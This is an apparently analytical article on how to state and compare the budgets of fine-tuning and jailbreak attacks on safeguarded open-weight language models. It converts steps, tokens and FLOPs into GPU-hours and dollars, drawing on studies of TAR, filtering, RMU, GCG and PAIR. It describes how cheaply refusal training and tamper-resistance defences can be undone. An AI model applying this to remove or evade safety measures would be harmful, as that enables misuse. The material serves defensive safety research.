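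Each 3,375-step attack used LoRA and went through 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs three times. With three learning rates, Zloczower and colleagues ran 72 attacks on defended models, plus 12 on the undefended originals. At each of the 21 checkpoints, they collected answers to 1,000 harmful prompts and scored them with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for the harmful request. They measured general ability as accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

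Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, with an average increase of 0.372 and a smallest increase of 0.022. After the attack with the highest learning rate, the undefended Llama-3.1 scored 0.528 and its six defended versions scored between 0.515 and 0.527, so after three epochs the defences made almost no difference to how harmful that model was.

Other combinations turned out differently. These are four of the runs at the highest learning rate:

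| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never exceeded 0.069 | fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

The attacker on Vaccine got a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one they downloaded. Attacking CTRAP did reduce the model's capability, but only modestly. With VAA on Qwen3, the attack reduced accuracy to roughly chance, and harmfulness peaked and then fell as training continued. A longer run is therefore not always a stronger attack. But an attacker can save checkpoints and keep the best one, so a developer should look at results throughout the run, not only at the end.

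VAA on Zephyr is the one clear success, and it held at all three learning rates. But the defended model scored only 0.425 for general ability before any attack, against 0.664 for the original. TAR also weakened the model. Qi and colleagues found that the retrained TAR model solved 4.8% of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, while the undefended model solved 74.4%. Withstanding a large attack budget is of little use if the defence makes the released model much weaker, because an attacker who wants a capable model can start from another one.

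Zloczower and colleagues' results can't show that any defence survived its published budget and failed just beyond it, because the team used one common attack rather than each defence's original test. The six defences they tested also didn't include TAR or RepNoise. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so those defences barely delayed the attack, at least as the team had built and configured them.

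Zloczower and colleagues list further limits. Each run used a single seed, so the differences between defences may be partly chance, which is a serious gap after the experience with TAR. All the attacks used one dataset and one objective. The attacker repeated the same 9,000 examples in every epoch, so the study doesn't show what more varied data would do. The team had also used the general-ability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences. The budget was three epochs, so VAA on Zephyr might still fail in a longer attack.

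### Bad unit or bad test?

Not all of these failures came from stating budgets in steps. When Qi and colleagues changed only the seed, the steps, tokens and computation all stayed the same, so TAR's claim would have been just as false with a budget in tokens or FLOPs. The same is true of changing the schedule. The defence failed, and so did the tests that had seemed to support it. The remedy is to run more attacks, with more seeds and settings, and report the worst result.

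Counting the tokens that contribute to the loss would have helped a little with the RepNoise training program, because it would have shown that the two attacks differed. For the longer runs, the choice of unit hardly mattered. Zloczower and colleagues used the same batches of the same examples throughout, so tripling the steps also tripled the text.

The unit matters when two attacks have different batch sizes. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, which restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions. They repeated the examples for 25 epochs at a batch size of 64, or about 50 steps. The attack with 10,000 harmful examples took 2,500 steps. The harmless-data attack therefore used about a fiftieth as many steps, a hundredth as many distinct examples, and a quarter as many examples counting repeats. By their own rough estimate for one of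 the two harmless datasets they tried, it used nearly half as much computation (4.2 × 10¹⁶ floating-point operations against 9.0 × 10¹⁶).

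## Are tokens or training examples a better unit than steps?

Tokens are a better unit than steps for comparing how much text two attacks used, because the total stays the same however the attacker divides the text into batches. Training examples have the same advantage, but only when both attacks use examples of about the same length. Neither unit measures how much the model learned from the text.

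Researchers also count tokens and examples in several ways. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model for three epochs on 1,000 questions with answers. Each question has 200 tokens, each answer has 300, and only the answers enter the loss. Five different counts describe this attack correctly:

| Count | Amount | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 1.5 million | How much text went through the model? |
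| Unique tokens | 500,000 | How much text did the attacker have to obtain? |
| Supervised tokens | 900,000 | How much text did the attacker train the model to predict? |
| Examples processed | 3,000 | How many sequences went into all the batches together? |
| Unique examples | 1,000 | How many items did the attacker have to write or collect? |

Tokens processed matter most if the attacker is short of computing power, and unique tokens matter most if the right text is hard to find. Counting supervised tokens allows a fairer comparison between a training program that masks the questions and one that doesn't. Zloczower and colleagues include repeats in their supervised-token axis, so it keeps growing through the second and third epochs even though the attacker obtains no new text.

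Examples are easy to count but have no standard size. One example may be a short question with its answer, a whole scientific paper, or a piece of a paper cut to fit the sequence length. Tokens vary much less in size, though different models split the same text into somewhat different numbers of tokens.

### A 10,000-step attack on filtered models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, stated their attack budget in both steps and tokens. They tested whether a model that never learned hazardous biology resists tampering better than one that learned it and then received a safeguard. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of some of them.

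A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of the text for a final phase of training. The weak filter was the same for the main set, but in the final phase it used a small classifier to restore nearly half of the flagged documents. For comparison, the team protected unfiltered models with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text.

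To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP but dropped 405 that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered model 34.7% and the weakly filtered model 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%. A second test scored each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the choices.

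The attack fine-tuned each model for two epochs on 24,453 documents about hazardous biology, totaling 305 million tokens. It used a batch size of 16, sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. On both tests, the filtered models resisted better than those with circuit breaking. The team claims that the filtered models resist up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

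The two budgets nearly agree. With full sequences, 10,000 steps would process

10,000 × 16 × 2,048 = 327.7 million tokens

or 7% more than the reported total. Either the average sequence had about 1,900 tokens, or the run had about 9,300 steps and the team rounded the number up. They also report 80,000 unique examples, which over two epochs gives the same 160,000 examples as 10,000 steps at batch size 16. An example here is therefore a piece of a document, with about three pieces to each document. The number of unique tokens is about 152 million, half the headline figure.

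The step count makes this attack look much larger than the token count does. Each pretraining step used about 4.2 million tokens, so the whole 10,000-step attack processed as much text as 73 pretraining steps, or less than 0.06% of the text the model had already seen. O'Brien and colleagues say that the budget isn't very large in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, which would make unique tokens the more informative of the two token counts.

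This attack may also not have been the strongest possible with 305 million tokens. The plots show the average of the four runs, which can hide the worst one, as it did with TAR. The paper gives a single learning rate for full fine-tuning and LoRA. If the LoRA runs used it, their rate was about a fiftieth of the best LoRA rate that O'Neill and colleagues found on other tasks. In a side experiment with models trained on deliberately false biology, O'Brien and colleagues found that a warmup made the attacks slightly more successful. They tuned their attacks but expect that other attacks could extract more. The filtered models also started only about nine points below the unfiltered one, which made it hard to tell a partial recovery from a full one.

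### Earlier attacks, recounted in examples

O'Brien and colleagues compare their attack with ten earlier papers whose experiments tried to recover hazardous biology from models with at least a billion parameters. Two of these are the TAR paper by Tamirisa and colleagues and the retests by Qi and colleagues. The others are by Hu, Łucki and Sheshadri with their respective colleagues and by Deeb and Roger (all 2024), and by Che, Fan, Muhamed and Qian with theirs (all 2025). For each paper, the comparison lists the largest number of unique examples, the largest batch size and the largest number of steps. Multiplying steps by batch size gives the number of examples processed, and a different order:

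| Attack by | Unique examples | Batch size | Steps | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
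| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |

The attack by Łucki and colleagues ranks second in steps but only seventh in examples processed, because each of its 3,000 steps used a single example. The TAR attacks rank sixth in steps but tie for second in examples processed. O'Brien and colleagues trained for 20 times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues but processed only 2.5 times as many examples, and only about 1.5 times as many unique ones.

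The products in the last column may be too high, because a paper's largest batch size and largest number of steps may come from different runs. If a team ran 16 steps at a batch size of 8 and two steps at a batch size of 64, the column would show 1,024 examples, although each run processed only 128. Most of the products still look plausible. In eight of the eleven rows, the product is within 1% of a whole number of passes through the unique examples, as one would expect if both figures came from the same run. The products for TAR and for Qi and colleagues also match settings that those teams used, though most TAR attacks had a batch size of 64 and so processed 32,000 examples.

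The 500 steps listed for TAR come from the later version of that paper. If the 5,000-step attacks in the first version had a batch size of 64, they processed 320,000 examples each, twice as many as O'Brien and colleagues' attack on the filtered models. That attack would still be the longest by steps, but not by examples.

Their comparison doesn't include sequence length, so we can't convert the last column into tokens. If the TAR attacks had used sequences of 512 tokens, the 2.5-fold lead in examples would become about a 10-fold lead in tokens. The figures also show how long each team trained, whether or not the safeguard held. O'Brien and colleagues note that Qi and colleagues trained for much longer than a successful attack required, so a high place in the table isn't evidence of a durable safeguard.

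### What a token count leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attack with the same settings but replaced the biology documents with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A token budget is therefore incomplete without a description of the text's subject matter, and relevance matters most when the model lacks the knowledge.

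The amount of text needed also depends on what the attacker wants to change. *Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) reports that ten examples can be enough to undo refusal training. Even at 500 tokens each, that is 5,000 unique tokens, about a thirty-thousandth of the unique text in the attack on the filtered models. A model trained to refuse usually still has the knowledge and ability to answer, so the attack only has to change how it responds, whereas an attack on a filtered model has to teach it the facts.

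O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data protects against precise knowledge but not against tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, which a model can show without knowing much. They tested this on another team's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of which had been trained without toxic and harmful text. Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance for five epochs (1,218 steps) worked almost as well on that model as on the unfiltered one. These models are small, but the result supports treating refusal and missing knowledge separately. A refusal safeguard that survives a million tokens may be impressive, but the same budget would be a weak test of missing knowledge.

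Token counts don't measure the quality of text, so a million tokens of clear explanation count the same as a million tokens of garbled text. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet has a good understanding of how the effort put into a dataset affects the success of fine-tuning on it.

Repeating examples raises the number of tokens processed without adding new information. Sheshadri and colleagues' 40 examples, for instance, were two examples seen 20 times each. Training on them took as much compute as training on 40 different examples of the same length, but the attacker needed only two examples of hazardous text. Reporting unique tokens and the number of epochs covers both measures, because readers can multiply them to get the total.

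Like a step count, a token count doesn't show the learning rate or the size of the model. Size matters because a model with ten times as many parameters needs roughly ten times as much computation to process each token.

A training budget doesn't count text that the attacker puts in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no safeguard in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. An attacker who already has the right document may not need to train the model on it.

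The number of tokens a model processes can differ greatly from the amount it learns. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in a pretraining experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to keep the Spanish in a small reserved set of weights, which they then set to zero. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was not labeled as Spanish. The finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 tokens of Spanish.

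They therefore describe what the model learned as equivalent to 965,000 tokens of ordinary training, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish text it had processed. One could express the result of an attack the same way, but this would require training a series of models on known amounts of the relevant text, which is affordable at 64 million parameters but very expensive at 7 billion.

### Relearning cost as a multiple

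Several recent papers measure how much fine-tuning it takes to bring a model back to the level of one that never had a safeguard. Researchers call this relearning, and they often report the fine-tuning needed to undo one safeguard as a multiple of that needed to undo another. The usual safeguard for comparison is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which, like TAR's first stage, steers a finished model's internal representations of unwanted text towards a random vector.

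Shilov and colleagues compared RMU with filtering and with their own method of reserved weights. They used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The weak filter removed articles about biology, and the strict filter also removed those about medicine, chemistry and the environment. The attack fine-tuned all the weights on equal parts of biology and other text until the model predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model did.

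| Safeguard | Steps | Biology tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 26 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 170 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 184 million |
| Reserved weights | 350 | 92 million | 184 million |

The paper reports only the biology tokens, and the last column doubles them because biology made up half the mixture. Both columns are legitimate, but comparing the 92 million with another paper's total for all tokens would give an error of a factor of two. The ratio between reserved weights and RMU is seven in every column.

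Unlike the ratio, an absolute token count can be compared with the amount of biology text in the original training data. Biology made up 3.7% of that data, or about 137 million tokens. Undoing the reserved-weights method or the strict filter therefore took about two thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model saw in all of its training. Undoing RMU took about a tenth as much. By this measure, the two stronger safeguards come fairly close to making the attacker teach the subject from scratch, at least in a very small model.

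Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared three filters: one removes whole documents, one leaves medical tokens in the text but excludes them from the loss, and one replaces those tokens with a placeholder. For the attack, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers at whichever learning rate reached the unfiltered model's loss in the fewest steps. This is a fairer comparison than using one rate for all models, because the attack is tuned to each safeguard.

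At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. It took 3 times as many when medical tokens had been excluded from the loss, and 13 times as many when they had been replaced. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as the attack began. A high loss at release is therefore poor evidence that relearning will take many tokens.

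Rathi and Radford also report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the filter that replaces medical tokens. A model trained on unfiltered text needs only a seven-thousandth of the pretraining compute to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does. This multiple measures how little medicine the filtered model learned in pretraining, not how well it resists tampering. Against fine-tuning, the same filter was 13 times as hard to undo as RMU.

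Some papers state the relearning budget as a share of the removed text instead. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) attacks each model by fine-tuning it on a random tenth of the text it was meant to forget, or 1% of the full dataset. This tests whether a small part of the text brings back the rest, which matters when an attacker can find only some of it. But the same share is a larger budget when the dataset is larger, and converting it into tokens requires the size of the dataset and the number of epochs.

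Different papers report quite different multiples, even for similar safeguards. Undoing a filter that removes whole documents took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU in Rathi and Radford's largest model, and about 6.5 times as many in Shilov and colleagues' model with the weak filter. O'Brien and colleagues put the advantage of filtering at more than tenfold, but they compared it with other safeguards and used a different test. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtering and RMU widens as models grow, so model size can't explain why Shilov and colleagues found a larger multiple in a model only a seventh of the size. The subject removed, the quality of the filter and the attack settings also differed, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

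## How are tokens converted into FLOPs, and what does a FLOP count leave out?

Training a language model takes about six floating-point operations for each parameter and each token:

FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. Unlike a token count, the result depends on the model's size. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still treats it as the convention.

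### Where the six comes from

Nearly all of a model's parameters sit in matrices. For each token, the forward pass multiplies each of these parameters by one number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or about 2N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters.

The backward pass involves two calculations at each matrix. One finds how the loss depends on the matrix's inputs, so that the pass can continue to the previous layer. The other finds how the loss depends on the weights, so that the optimizer can update them. Each is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4N FLOPs per token and the two passes together take 6N. The optimizer's arithmetic adds a few operations per parameter, but only once per step, so it hardly matters when a batch contains thousands of tokens.

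D should include tokens masked out of the loss, because the forward and backward passes still process them. It should also include padding, unless the program skips it.

### Corrections to the rule

Researchers define N in two ways. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens and their positions into vectors), while the later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 6.86 billion parameters in total. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives 12 × 32 × 4,096² = 6.44 billion parameters without embeddings, which is 6% fewer.

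The rule also ignores part of the cost of attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on earlier ones. That part grows with the length of the sequence. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 2 × layers × sequence length × width per token in the forward pass. For a model of standard shape, the extra cost as a fraction of 2N is

sequence length / (12 × width)

In O'Brien and colleagues' attack, with sequences of 2,048 tokens, attention adds 4% to the FLOP count. At 49,152 tokens, it would double the count. The formula in *ScAn-Bench* (2026) has an attention term twice as large, probably because it counts all pairs of tokens, whereas a token in a language model attends only to earlier ones. With either formula, the correction is small for attacks with sequences of 512 to 2,048 tokens.

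The rule's assumption that a model uses every parameter once per token can cause a larger error. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its blocks, so N should be the number of active parameters. If a model has 100 billion parameters but uses 5 billion for each token, training it takes about 30 billion FLOPs per token, not 600 billion. The rule can also undercount FLOPs, as it would for the looped models in *Truncate or Not?*. These models run one block several times for each token, so the block's parameters should be counted once for every pass.

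To save memory, many programs store only some of the forward pass's intermediate results and recompute the rest when the backward pass needs them, which is called activation checkpointing. This adds work without training the model any further. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the coefficient from 6 to 8. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 in pretraining and attribute the excess over 6 mainly to checkpointing. A coefficient of 8 with 4% added for attention gives 8.33, so checkpointing and attention together may explain nearly all of the excess.

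LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, so the program can skip computing their gradients. It still has to carry the gradient back through every layer, so each token takes 2N FLOPs in the forward pass and 2N in the backward pass. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same reasoning for another method that keeps the main model's weights fixed. LoRA's small added matrices take the full 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, but at rank 16 they have less than 1% as many parameters as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. LoRA therefore takes a little over 4 FLOPs per parameter per token, about a third less than full fine-tuning.

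### The attack on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues' attack processed 305 million tokens with a 6.9-billion-parameter model:

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ = 1.26 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

Their four runs were split between full fine-tuning and LoRA. The count for one run depends on the method and on whether the program repeats the forward pass:

| Method | FLOPs per parameter and token | FLOPs for the attack |
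|---|---|---|
| LoRA | about 4 | 0.84 × 10¹⁹ |
| LoRA with full recomputation | about 6 | 1.26 × 10¹⁹ |
| Full fine-tuning | 6 | 1.26 × 10¹⁹ |
| Full fine-tuning with full recomputation | 8 | 1.68 × 10¹⁹ |

Two careful people could therefore report FLOP counts that differ by a factor of two for the same model and data. A developer can avoid this by stating N, D, the method and whether the count includes recomputation.

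By the same rule, pretraining the model on 550 billion tokens took 6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10¹¹ = 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs. The attack's 1.26 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs are about 0.055% of that. O'Brien and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²² for pretraining because they use their measured coefficient of 8.32. Dividing the attack's count by their figure gives 0.040%, but their figure includes recomputation and the attack's count does not.

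On a model with 70 billion parameters, the same 305 million tokens would take 1.28 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, ten times as many.

### Absolute FLOPs or a share of pretraining?

An absolute FLOP count can be converted into processor time and money, which helps show who could afford an attack. The share of pretraining compute shows how the attack compares with building the model. An attacker never needs more compute than it takes to train a comparable model from scratch, and O'Brien and colleagues tested their safeguard up to 0.055% of pretraining compute, about 1/1,800 of that maximum.

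Absolute FLOP counts can mislead when models differ in size. A developer can multiply the FLOPs in a durability claim by ten by running the same attack on a model ten times as large. Conversely, 1.26 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs cover 305 million tokens of training on the smaller model but only 30 million on a 70-billion-parameter one. However, Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given pretraining loss with fewer tokens. If the same is true of attacks, the FLOPs needed to defeat a safeguard grow more slowly than model size.

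Regulators already use a share of this kind. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the EU's AI Act. They generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The Commission made the threshold relative because a given modification takes more compute on a larger model. It accepts 6 × N × D as an estimate for dense models, allows an error of 30% and doesn't require modifiers to count recomputation. The threshold is six hundred times the compute of an attack at 0.055%, so most tampering would fall below it, however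 much the attack changed the model's risks. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have used compute to decide when a fine-tuned model counted as a new one.

The share of pretraining has its own weakness, because it depends on how long the developer trained the model. When the coefficient is the same for both computations, N cancels out and only the ratio of tokens remains. The Commission's examples include a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. The table applies the 305-million-token attack to that model and to three others, two of them hypothetical:

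| Model | Pretraining tokens | Attack FLOPs | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters (O'Brien and colleagues) | 550 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.055% |
| 70 billion parameters (hypothetical) | 550 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.055% |
| 70 billion parameters (hypothetical) | 15 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.0020% |
| 1.7 billion parameters (Commission's example) | 36 trillion | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0008% |

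The share falls by a factor of 65 from the first row to the last, although the attacker uses the same text. Someone who saw only the shares might think the attack on the last model's safeguard was trivial.

A small share of pretraining can also be a large amount of training on the relevant subject. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, undoing the strict filter took about 5% as many tokens as pretraining, but two thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model had seen. When a safeguard removes one subject, it is fairer to compare the attacker's compute with the compute originally used on that subject.

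### FLOPs as a measure of jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model past its refusal training without changing its weights. Researchers who study them usually count attempts, but the computation per attempt varies as much as the computation per fine-tuning step. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues therefore measured attacks in FLOPs in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026). They allowed up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests and added up the computation used by the target model, any helper model and the model that judged the answers.

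They compared three attacks. JailBroken puts the request into a ready-made template. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure. GCG uses the target's gradients to search for a string of tokens to append, and tries 128 candidates in every step. The table lists the average computation per request at which half the requests had succeeded, in trillions of FLOPs:

| Model | JailBroken | PAIR | GCG |
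|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.2 | 31.3 | never reached half |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, GCG took almost 18 times as much computation as JailBroken but succeeded less often, on 73% of requests after ten attempts compared with 94% for JailBroken. Extra safety training somewhat increased the computation needed for the two less demanding attacks but made GCG more effective, so a developer who measured only GCG would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other two.

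Ehghaghi and colleagues infer from a 20-fold rise in the FLOPs GCG uses that larger Qwen2.5 models resist it better. Much of that rise follows from how they count FLOPs, because each pass through a model 15 times as large counts as 15 times as many. GCG's success rate also falls from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, which is better evidence of resistance.

The absolute figures also need some caution. By the paper's formula, one verdict from the 8-billion-parameter judge, which reads about 2,000 tokens, should take about 32 trillion FLOPs, more than the table's total for JailBroken on any of these models. Counting the judge in full would narrow the gaps between the attacks, but leaving it out might be more realistic, since an attacker can read the answer instead.

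FLOPs allow a comparison between jailbreaks and fine-tuning, but the attacker spends compute on a jailbreak again for each new request, whereas one successful fine-tuning run can serve any number of requests.

### What the count leaves out

Two attacks can use the same number of FLOPs and have very different chances of success. Fine-tuning O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on Wikipedia articles, for instance, taught them no hazardous biology. A FLOP count leaves out the work of finding the right text. It also leaves out the skill needed to devise an effective training schedule. The warmup schedule that reliably defeated TAR took no more computation than the schedules that often failed.

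An attack that takes few FLOPs can still need more memory than the attacker has. In a common set-up, full fine-tuning with AdamW needs 16 bytes per parameter, for the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, that is 110 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. LoRA needs about 14 gigabytes for the fixed weights, plus a little for the added matrices. It saves most of the memory but only a third of the FLOPs, and for an attacker with a single graphics card, memory determines whether the attack is possible. Mixture-of-experts models take few FLOPs per token, but the attacker still has to store all the parameters.

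Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs may not reflect memory bandwidth limits, delays, or how far an attacker can spread the work over several chips. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, records FLOPs, elapsed time and the number of queries separately, because an attack that is efficient by one measure may be slow or conspicuous by another.

The FLOP count for one successful run also excludes the work that came before it. O'Brien and colleagues' four runs together took about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, more than three times the figure for one full fine-tuning run. That total leaves out further experiments in which they mixed Wikipedia articles into the biology documents, which did not improve the attack. The count also omits work done by other people. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that looking up a ready-made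 jailbreak in a table would count as a zero-FLOP attack. With open-weight models, the equivalent is downloading a copy whose safeguard someone else has already removed.

Some attacks need so little training that a compute budget hardly constrains them. The 2023 attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat trained on ten harmful examples for five epochs. If each example had 500 tokens, the attack took about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 1/12,000 of the compute used in the attack on the filtered models. The same model would use as much compute to write 150 answers of 500 tokens each.

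O'Brien and colleagues also tried attacks that don't train the weights. In one, they used 64 steps with batches of 16 to search for changes to the model's internal activations that would make it answer hazardous biology questions correctly. At 300 tokens per question, this would take at most 8.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, since the attack needs no weight gradients. It worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when they could see all four answer choices, but failed when the test scored each answer separately, so the models may only have become better at guessing. Another attack put 16 questions with their answers into the prompt. The filtered models resisted this attack less well than models with circuit breaking did, although the filtered models had withstood fine-tuning far better. A durability claim that stated only how many FLOPs of fine-tuning the safeguard survived would leave out both differences.

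## What does an attack cost in hours and dollars?

At October 2026 rental prices, the computing for a fine-tuning attack on a model with about 7 billion parameters costs anything from less than a dollar to about $200. Three formulas lead from the FLOP count to the bill:

GPU-hours = FLOPs / (peak rate × utilization × 3,600)

dollars = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

wall-clock time = GPU-hours / number of GPUs

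The peak rate is the manufacturer's stated maximum number of operations per second for the chip. Utilization is the share of that peak a run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds into hours. The third formula has a limit, because extra chips can speed up only the work within each step.

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format they used. The H200 has the same peak and more memory. Real runs stay below the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. According to an engineering handbook that the team cites, an H100 reaches at most 794.5 trillion operations per second even when it only multiplies matrices.

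During pretraining, each chip averaged 558 trillion operations per second, or 56% of its peak. This rate includes the parts of the forward pass that the program repeated to save memory. One pretraining run took 15,632 GPU-hours. Its utilization was 41% by the 6 × N × D rule, which ignores repeated work. Estimating GPU-hours from a 6 × N × D count and the 56% figure would therefore give a result more than a quarter too low.

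### Seventeen hours on two H200s

O'Brien and colleagues report that their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, which makes 34 GPU-hours. One full fine-tuning run took 1.26 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the implied utilization is

1.26 × 10¹⁹ / (34 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) = 10%

That is a quarter of what the same team achieved in pretraining. At 40%, the attack would take about 9 GPU-hours, or 4.5 hours on the two chips.

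Part of the gap may come from what the 17 hours include. The team tested the models at several points during the attacks but doesn't say whether the 17 hours include that testing. The paper also doesn't make clear whether 17 hours is the time for each of the four runs or for all four together. The four runs took about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total, so if 17 hours covers all four, utilization was 35% and an average run took 8.5 GPU-hours. That reading is plausible because 35% is a more ordinary utilization for fine-tuning. A range of about 9 to 34 GPU-hours per run covers both readings.

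Utilization can also be far lower than 10%. The team's filtering of the training data took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Running the filters took about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the chips averaged less than 1% of their peak throughput. One likely reason is that the blocklist ran on CPUs. The whole filtering effort used less than 1% of the FLOPs of a pretraining run, but the filtering run alone used 18% of the GPU-hours.

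Small attacks also use chips inefficiently. By the earlier estimate, the ten-example attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat took about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which an H100 at 40% utilization would finish in two and a half seconds. Starting the program and loading the model would take longer than the training. Small batches are inefficient too, because in full fine-tuning AdamW reads and rewrites about 200 gigabytes of weights, gradients and running averages after every step, however little text the step contained.

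### What a GPU-hour costs

Nebius, a company that rents out computing power, raised its on-demand price for an H200 from $4.50 to $5.40 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Its H100 price went from $3.85 to $4.50. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two lower prices for the H100 in the middle of that month. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53. Applied to the attack on the filtered models, these prices give:

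| Chip and kind of price | Per GPU-hour | 9 GPU-hours | 34 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, Nebius, until 30 September 2026 | $4.50 | $41 | $153 |
| H200, Nebius, from 1 October 2026 | $5.40 | $49 | $184 |
| H100, Nebius, from 1 October 2026 | $4.50 | $41 | $153 |
| H100, median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $32 | $120 |
| H100, transaction index, October 2026 | $2.74 | $25 | $93 |

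The H100 rows assume the attack takes as many hours as on H200s, which is reasonable as long as the model fits in the H100's smaller memory.

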